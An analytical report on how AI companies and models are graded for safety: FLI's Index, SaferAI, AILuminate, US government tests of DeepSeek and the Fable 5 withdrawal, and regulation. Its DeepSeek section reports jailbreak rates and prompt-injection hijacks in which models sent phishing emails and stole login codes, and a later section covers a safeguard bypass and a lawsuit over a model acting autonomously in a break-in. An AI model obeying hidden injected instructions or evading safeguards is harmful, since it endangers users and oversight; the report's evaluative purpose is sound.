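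The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains the scale in whole letters only, with a D worth 1 and an F worth 0. Rounding down on that scale would fail five companies, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also scored below 1. A headline about three failing companies therefore partly reflects how scores are converted to letters, since the same nine scores can produce one, three or five failures. Rounding down is an ordinary rule, and the Institute has applied it consistently, so there is no reason to think it chose the rule to fail more companies.

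A single reviewer can also change a company's overall grade. In the previous edition, the Institute required grades from at least three reviewers in each domain. If three people grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a whole letter, its overall score rises by 1 ÷ 3 ÷ 6, or about 0.056, which is more than the 0.05 by which xAI missed a D-.

Existential safety is the weakest domain regardless of how the scores are rounded. Six of the nine companies got an F in it, and the best grade in the Institute's table was a D+, although its summary lists the best as a C-. OpenAI's overall grade is also inconsistent, appearing as a C+ in one passage and a C in the table. Rounding down produces a C, so the C+ is probably a mistake, perhaps left over from the previous edition.

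### Whether grades have risen or fallen

The Future of Life Institute published its first *AI Safety Index* in 2024, giving Meta an F and xAI a D-, according to the United Nations University. Scores for the next two editions come from the Institute's *AI Safety Index* reports of July and December 2025.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
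| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of these seven | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average score rose and then fell most of the way back, so there is no clear trend. The number of overall Fs went from two to none to three, which makes the change look much larger. One of those three Fs went to Mistral, which the Institute had not graded before. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03.

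DeepSeek's score, which nearly tripled in five months and then lost most of the gain, is the hardest to explain. Two reviewers joined the panel for the winter edition, and the Institute began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not mark Chinese companies down merely for publishing fewer voluntary promises. The summary may explain the rise, since Z.ai's score jumped too, but it doesn't explain the fall, because it was still in use in 2026. By then two reviewers had left and one had joined, and the Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. DeepSeek's behavior may also have changed. The Institute could separate these causes by asking its current panel to regrade an old set of evidence.

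A steady score can also hide a change in policy. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the edition after it withdrew its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also praised the new policy's detail and its provision for outside reviews, and this praise evidently outweighed the criticism in the average.

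### What silence costs

In each of the last two editions, five companies answered the Institute's survey and took the top five places. Meta rose from sixth in 2025, when it did not answer, to fourth in 2026, when it did. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh.

Companies that take safety seriously are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so this doesn't prove that answering raises a grade. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. But answering gives reviewers more to credit, and one of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company completed the survey. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A on that one would add 4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or 0.067, to the overall score, which could have lifted xAI out of an F.

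The Institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about its practices. Reviewers interpreted the lack of information about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral very differently. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

Reviewers have good reason to lower a company's grade when it doesn't disclose its safety practices. A company that builds powerful models should have to show that it manages the risks, and without a penalty for silence, the companies with the most to hide would disclose the least. But an F given for silence means that outsiders have no evidence of safety, which is a weaker claim than that the company is dangerous. With a separate mark for insufficient evidence, readers would know which claim the reviewers were making. The Institute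 also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, so a company with good documents and poor practices could get a higher grade than it deserves.

Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the Index penalises open models, which customers can download, adapt and protect in their own way. This is partly right, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that gives its models away can hardly do that. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework while releasing open models. It promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and had not done so when the Institute graded it.

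### Which outside testers accept payment

The 2026 survey is useful whatever one thinks of the grades, because for the first time the Institute asked companies to describe their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator, and the evaluator's commercial dependence on them. These are obvious questions after the experiment in Gujarat.

OpenAI's answer is the most detailed. It offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. It named three testers with no financial ties to it: METR and the British and American government institutes. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, only as having no governance ties, so they presumably accept payment. OpenAI also gives every tester free use of its models, which it does not regard as a financial incentive.

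Google DeepMind said it had commissioned tests from independent organisations, which the survey defined as having no financial or governance ties to the company. It then said that it pays its testers regardless of their conclusions, but did not say which ones it pays. The Institute recorded no information on the financial independence of Anthropic's or Meta's evaluators.

Payment does not show that a tester was lenient, since auditors were also paid under Gujarat's reformed system. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose their own testers, and each company has the final say over what its model documentation includes about the testers' findings. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, too late to inform the decision to use it internally.

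### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

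Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. None of the twelve scored above 10% on finding unfamiliar risks. These scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, and SaferAI has updated its ratings since.

SaferAI sets no pass mark, so nobody formally fails. Many American schools give an F for anything below 60%, and by that rule all twelve would fail. Yet when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded safety frameworks in late 2025, using indicators borrowed from SaferAI, they gave Anthropic a C+ for the same policy. The two groups may still have agreed about its contents, because SaferAI was comparing it with practices that other industries took decades to develop, a very high standard for a young field.

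Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. This makes it harder for companies to argue that the standard is unrealistic, since each commitment behind that score already appears in some company's framework. But even this hypothetical company would miss almost half the marks, which shows how far the standard is above current practice.

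SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. But SaferAI mostly scores whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, so a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any model to reach. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can use the published reasoning to check whether G42 deserved its score.

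### How a weak field can earn good marks

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots on a relative scale. Its *AILuminate* benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice on subjects such as health. The grade depends on how often the chatbot's answers break the benchmark's rules compared with those of a reference system. The reference combines results from the two safest small models that anyone can download, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

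The table applies the published scale to two invented reference systems, one that breaks the rules in 2% of its answers and one that does so in 10%.

| Grade | Rule-breaking answers | Reference at 2% | Reference at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% | Below 5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 5% to 15% |
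| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 3% to 6% | 15% to 30% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Above 6% | Above 30% |

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* shows that only the top grade has a fixed limit. The other grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference, so a chatbot that breaks the rules in 8% of its answers can be graded Poor against one reference and Good against another. If all chatbots were equally bad, including the small models in the reference, they would all be graded Good.

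xAI's comparison with competitors' models and OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals have the same weakness. Relative standards can rise as well as fall. If small models became safer and MLCommons updated its reference, a company that did nothing would see its grade drop.

MLCommons openly describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art. This definition helps businesses choose between chatbots and avoids having to decide what rate of harmful answers is acceptable, which nobody knows how to do. But a buyer who reads only the word "Good" may take it to mean safe. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that the benchmark's first version covered only English and single exchanges, so it could miss harm that develops over a long conversation.

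Absolute grading still involves some comparison. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results "stronger than expected", and the Institute calls Anthropic's framework "comparatively detailed". It is hard to grade nine companies in one sitting without judging each against the others.

### The Institute's own interests

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI more strictly. Fortune (2025) reported that its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor grades of late 2025 on a lack of regulation. Good grades would have weakened his argument. Unlike METR, which has a reason to avoid offending companies, the Institute has a reason to find fault with them, so its failing grades need as much scrutiny as passing grades from other assessors.

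The Institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Companies that are trying to build superintelligence are unlikely to sign. Like the indicator for completing the survey, this one is among ten in a single domain, so with equal weights it would account for less than 2% of the overall score. That is too little to explain the low grades of DeepSeek or Mistral, but the indicator is hard to defend as a measure of safety practice, because a company could reject the ban and still handle its models carefully.

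The Institute's staff do not give the grades, which helps. But they choose the reviewers, and Axios notes that several are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. People who study these risks are likely to worry about them, so a panel without such concerns would be hard to assemble and might know less. The Institute could still add a few qualified sceptics and see whether their grades differed.

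Outsiders could not see such a difference, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A published C might mean that all the reviewers chose a C or that half chose an A and half an F. Confidentiality protects academics who may later want a company's funding or cooperation, but the Institute could keep that protection and still publish the range of grades in each domain without names.

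### Whether a grade has changed a company's conduct

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them now take part, when at first there was little interest, though xAI has stopped taking part. Participation shows that some companies care about the Index, but not that they have made their models safer.

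Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change caused by the Index. The Institute asks companies detailed questions about how they treat employees who report safety problems, and in December 2025 it noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon. Anthropic had published it by the following summer. But it linked the new text to changes in its Responsible Scaling Policy and did not mention a grade, so it may have published the policy even without the Index.

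Meta's rise from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026 may have had causes other than bad publicity. Meta has published a safety framework, but it had promised one at the Seoul summit, months before the first Index appeared. The Institute itself says Meta has taken more interest in severe risks since a change of leadership.

Other companies ignored the advice or did the opposite. In December 2025 the Institute told xAI to adopt measurable thresholds, and six months later xAI deleted its two numerical limits. The Institute urged DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish full safety frameworks, and had to repeat the request to all three in July 2026. It also found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened their promises to pause.

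Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A low grade might influence AI companies in this way without any of them admitting it. Grades could also influence customers, as eWeek considers the Index useful to businesses choosing an AI supplier. But there seems to be no public example so far of an AI company delaying a model or losing a customer because of a grade.

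## US government verdicts on DeepSeek and Claude Fable 5

A company can ignore a bad grade from a campaign group, but a government may be able to take its product off the market. In September 2025 a research centre at the US Commerce Department published detailed test results that reflected badly on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer over which the department had no direct power. In June 2026 the department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, but it published almost none of its evidence.

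### What the tests of DeepSeek found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it used 19 public and private benchmarks.

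The largest differences were in security. CAISI tested how easily users could jailbreak the models and how easily outsiders could hijack them with instructions hidden in content such as emails. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow these hidden instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked models sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

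The table combines NIST's jailbreaking result with more detailed figures from *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

| Test | DeepSeek model | Result | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% |
| Tried to steal two-factor login codes when hijacked | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% |
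| Repeated them in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% |

NIST's headline figure was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In English, DeepSeek's V3.1 echoed only about twice as many as the American models, and 5% of its answers repeated them.

The jailbreaking result may matter less than the hijacking result. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models and remove their refusals, so a determined criminal doesn't need a jailbreak. Hijacking endangers honest users, who may not know that someone else is controlling their software.

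CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind in "performance, cost, security and adoption", and that their security faults and censorship might put developers, consumers and national security at risk. It did not say what rate of jailbreaking or hijacking would be acceptable, so in practice the American models were the standard. Cost and adoption measure which country is winning and have little to do with safety.

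Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further and said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests cannot support such a broad claim, because CAISI examined only one company from one country.

### Whether rivalry made CAISI harsher

CAISI had reasons to look for faults. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate China's leading models, and Lutnick called the result a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its duties. It also relies on voluntary agreements with American developers, so it works with DeepSeek's competitors.

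CAISI's best protection against bias was giving American models the same tests. If the hijacking attacks had been unreasonably difficult to resist, the American models would have done badly too. But the assessor's choice of what to test for can still favour one side. CAISI tested whether models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a fault most likely in Chinese models, and NIST's announcement mentions no equivalent test for American government narratives.

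The set-up may also have favoured the American models. Ticong reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's own service, so the tests left out any extra filters on that service. This is fair for a business that wants to run the model itself, since it would not have those filters either, but it may understate the safety of DeepSeek's own app. The closest American comparison is gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, but the headline figures do not show its results separately.

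CAISI's later work is evidence against a simple charge of hostility. CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. That month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

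| Model | Ability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models | No results in the May report |
| GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release | Resisted every public hijacking attack, but never refused to help develop software attacks in ten tasks |
| Kimi K3 | Well behind the leading American models at hacking | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

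In 2025 CAISI found that an American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An assessor determined to discredit DeepSeek would be unlikely to have volunteered that. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst. Developers have interests too, and the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put the model only about two months behind.

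In separate tests, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind at hacking, though by less than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. Britain is an American ally, but its institute does not have CAISI's instructions to assess adversaries.

Rivalry may more clearly influence how officials describe a result. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests that OpenAI used for Astra, while the leading American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Someone who wants America to stay ahead would see the low score as a weakness in the Chinese model, while someone worried about criminals would find it reassuring. In 2025 CAISI listed weaker hacking ability among DeepSeek's shortcomings, although that made the models less dangerous.

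Rivalry also seems to affect what CAISI publishes. Every evaluation of a named model that NIST lists since the centre became CAISI in June 2025 is of a Chinese model. American models appear as comparisons, and the Kimi K3 study did not name the best of them. The centre had earlier tested how easily attackers could hijack Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's account of that work is technical and introduces Sonnet as one of the top performers at resisting such attacks.

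The measurements look reasonably sound, but the published record is lopsided. Readers can learn a good deal about DeepSeek's faults, while the government might report similar faults in an American model only to its developer, under a voluntary agreement.

### Three days on the market

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters meant to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind.

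The US government, the British institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test the filters. Together, the testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past them, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

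Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it had received only "verbal evidence" of this. It objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

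According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, and in one case the model had also written code to demonstrate an attack. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration.

If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and was defending its own product. A harmless example also does not rule out that the technique could unlock something worse. Without the government's analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether it had evidence of that or overreacted to an unimpressive finding.

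### An export rule for a safety problem

Commerce used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It does not normally publish them. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own staff.

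The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence services might obtain, particularly the services of countries such as China and Russia.

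The order was a strange way to deal with faulty safeguards, because it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, and American criminals could use a bypass as easily as foreign ones. It protected the public from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale in the United States with the same alleged fault.

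Checking passports would not have been enough. Many companies build AI models into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that foreign employees or contractors might use a controlled model through that software without logging in to Anthropic's service.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power it claimed. Mayer Brown objected mainly that people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive a copy of the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it could not already do so.

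The rule on military intelligence was also an awkward basis for the order, because the rule covers particular countries and the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of that worry.

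An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Because Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, the courts may never decide whether it did.

### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. Restoring it first made sense if the worry was who might misuse the model, since Commerce could approve a short list of organisations but not the general public.

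Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests, although by Anthropic's own account it removed very little danger.

Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that the licence requirement ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of these extended work it was already doing with the government.

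None of this obviously addressed foreigners' use of Fable 5, which the order had restricted. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had satisfied the department on that point. Most likely, officials cared mainly about the bypass and restricted use by foreigners because export law was the tool they had.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, it is puzzling that the Commerce Department had just restricted the model over safeguards its own experts thought highly of. The experts may have reached this view only after the order, or officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes no evaluation of Fable 5, so the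 public has only Anthropic's description of a favourable result.

### Politics and the limits on OpenAI's Sol

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

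This history made some observers suspect that the June order was a punishment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security.

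Officials may also have acted in good faith. Anthropic had told the public that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and its main argument for releasing Fable 5 was that the safeguards would hold. Officials who believed the warning had good reason to take a report of a bypass seriously, even if they misjudged its importance.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, the model family that includes Sol, to a small group of approved customers. Axios and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, both reported that it did so at the government's request. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its 2026 Index that similar restrictions later reached Sol, but this is only partly right. There is no sign of an export-control order, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that people were already using.

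The government's request to OpenAI was probably harder to refuse than it sounds, because officials had just shown what they could do to a company's newest model. The request also weakens the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. Still, OpenAI could plan its launch around the government's concerns, while Anthropic had to switch off a model within hours, even though it too had worked with the government before release.

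### The two cases by the same questions

Neither company knew beforehand what would count as a failure. CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models and set no pass mark. The Commerce Department had no published rule on how serious a bypass must be before the department restricts a model.

CAISI's figures show why such a rule is necessary. In 2025 the American models answered 8% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, and CAISI treated this as a good result compared with DeepSeek's. If any successful bypass justified a recall, those American models should have been recalled too. The government could reasonably reply that a bypass matters more when the model is much better at hacking, but that argument requires a standard that weighs the bypass and the ability together, and nobody had agreed on one.

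Anthropic has since begun drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. Since Anthropic proposed these criteria just after a dispute in which they would have helped its case, outsiders should look at them carefully before governments adopt them.

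Outsiders can check much of the evidence against DeepSeek by downloading the same models and rerunning the public benchmarks, though not CAISI's private ones. In the Fable 5 case, the government published neither Amazon's report nor its own analysis. Anthropic at first received only a verbal account, though it later reviewed the evidence with officials.

DeepSeek could dispute CAISI's findings publicly while its models stayed available, though NIST's announcement mentions no response from the company. Anthropic had to comply before arguing its case. It had direct access to senior officials and enough staff to build a new filter in about two weeks. A smaller developer might have stayed shut down much longer.

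The order against Anthropic had an immediate effect, while CAISI's warning about DeepSeek had little visible effect on users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Businesses chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the best models. Some businesses may have avoided DeepSeek because of CAISI's results, but nobody has measured how many.

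## Laws and proposals that attach consequences to a failed assessment

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export-control powers because no federal law was designed for models with weak safeguards. The European Union has such a law, and some American states have passed milder versions. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed three more. These laws and bills differ mainly in who decides that a model has failed and whether the company can sell it while disputing that decision.

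### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale. A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must test the model, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

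Companies that sign the Code set their own threshold for failure. They must define measurable risk tiers, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must fix the problem and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

Companies must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could become important because so few organisations can assess a frontier model.

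The European Commission's AI Office can challenge the company's judgement. It can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If these checks raise serious concern, the Commission can require better safeguards, and it can restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to reply before the Commission fines it and can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

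These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so the courts have had no time to test them.

### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, including some that they never release.

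California makes a company's own standard for failure enforceable but does not set one itself or require an outside assessment, so the law is only as strict as the company's framework. That standard can be difficult to apply. OpenAI and its critics, for example, could not agree on what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The penalty is also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company covered by these rules. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual turnover above €500 million is 3% of that turnover, or about 11 days' worth.

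Private plaintiffs cannot collect that penalty, but they have begun to cite the law in their own lawsuits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a California law on computer crime, and they cite the state's frontier AI act to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously.

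New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have set a legal standard for failure, though a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the text close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

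Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits of large developers. These audits can catch a company that breaks its promises, but if the auditor checks the company only against its own framework, a company with a weak framework can still pass.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the findings.

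Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a government task force. The companies are to hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, but nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish.

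The table compares the accord with the EU's rules and California's law.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | The company, though the AI Office can send its own experts | The company, if it wants one | The company |
| Who sets the failing line | The company, though the AI Office can challenge it | The company | The company |
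| What the company must publish | Summaries, where needed to reduce the risk | Its framework and a report on each new model | A timetable for technical controls |
| Who must act on a bad finding | The company, and the Commission can force it to | The company, if its framework requires it | The company, overseen by its board committee |
| How the company can contest it | By replying to the Commission, then in the EU's courts | In court, if the attorney general sues | It has no binding order to contest |

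In all three, the company normally chooses its assessor and drafts the threshold for failing. Only the EU lets an outsider overrule the company.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord does not define "independent." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would keep their promise. An auditor could also agree to leave the biggest risks out of its assessment, or review controls it had helped design. This gap is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from the accreditation rules she recommends.

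The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, gives a stricter definition. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It says they should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

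These conditions would rule out the worst arrangements, but a company could still drop a strict evaluator and hire a more lenient one, as factories in Gujarat could. Assigning evaluators at random would prevent this, as would long contracts that the company can't end early.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues offered a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They propose that auditors use confidential evidence to check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet outside standards. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend disclosing financial ties, standardising audit terms so that companies can't seek out easy audits, and making people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits.

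The most useful idea from Brundage and colleagues is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and must take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they see more of the company's internal evidence and look at the organisation as well as its models. AAL-3 requires much deeper and more continuous access. AAL-4 checks are meant to work even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor, and rival countries might want that level of confidence before relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-1 as a starting point and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, since nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the highest levels.

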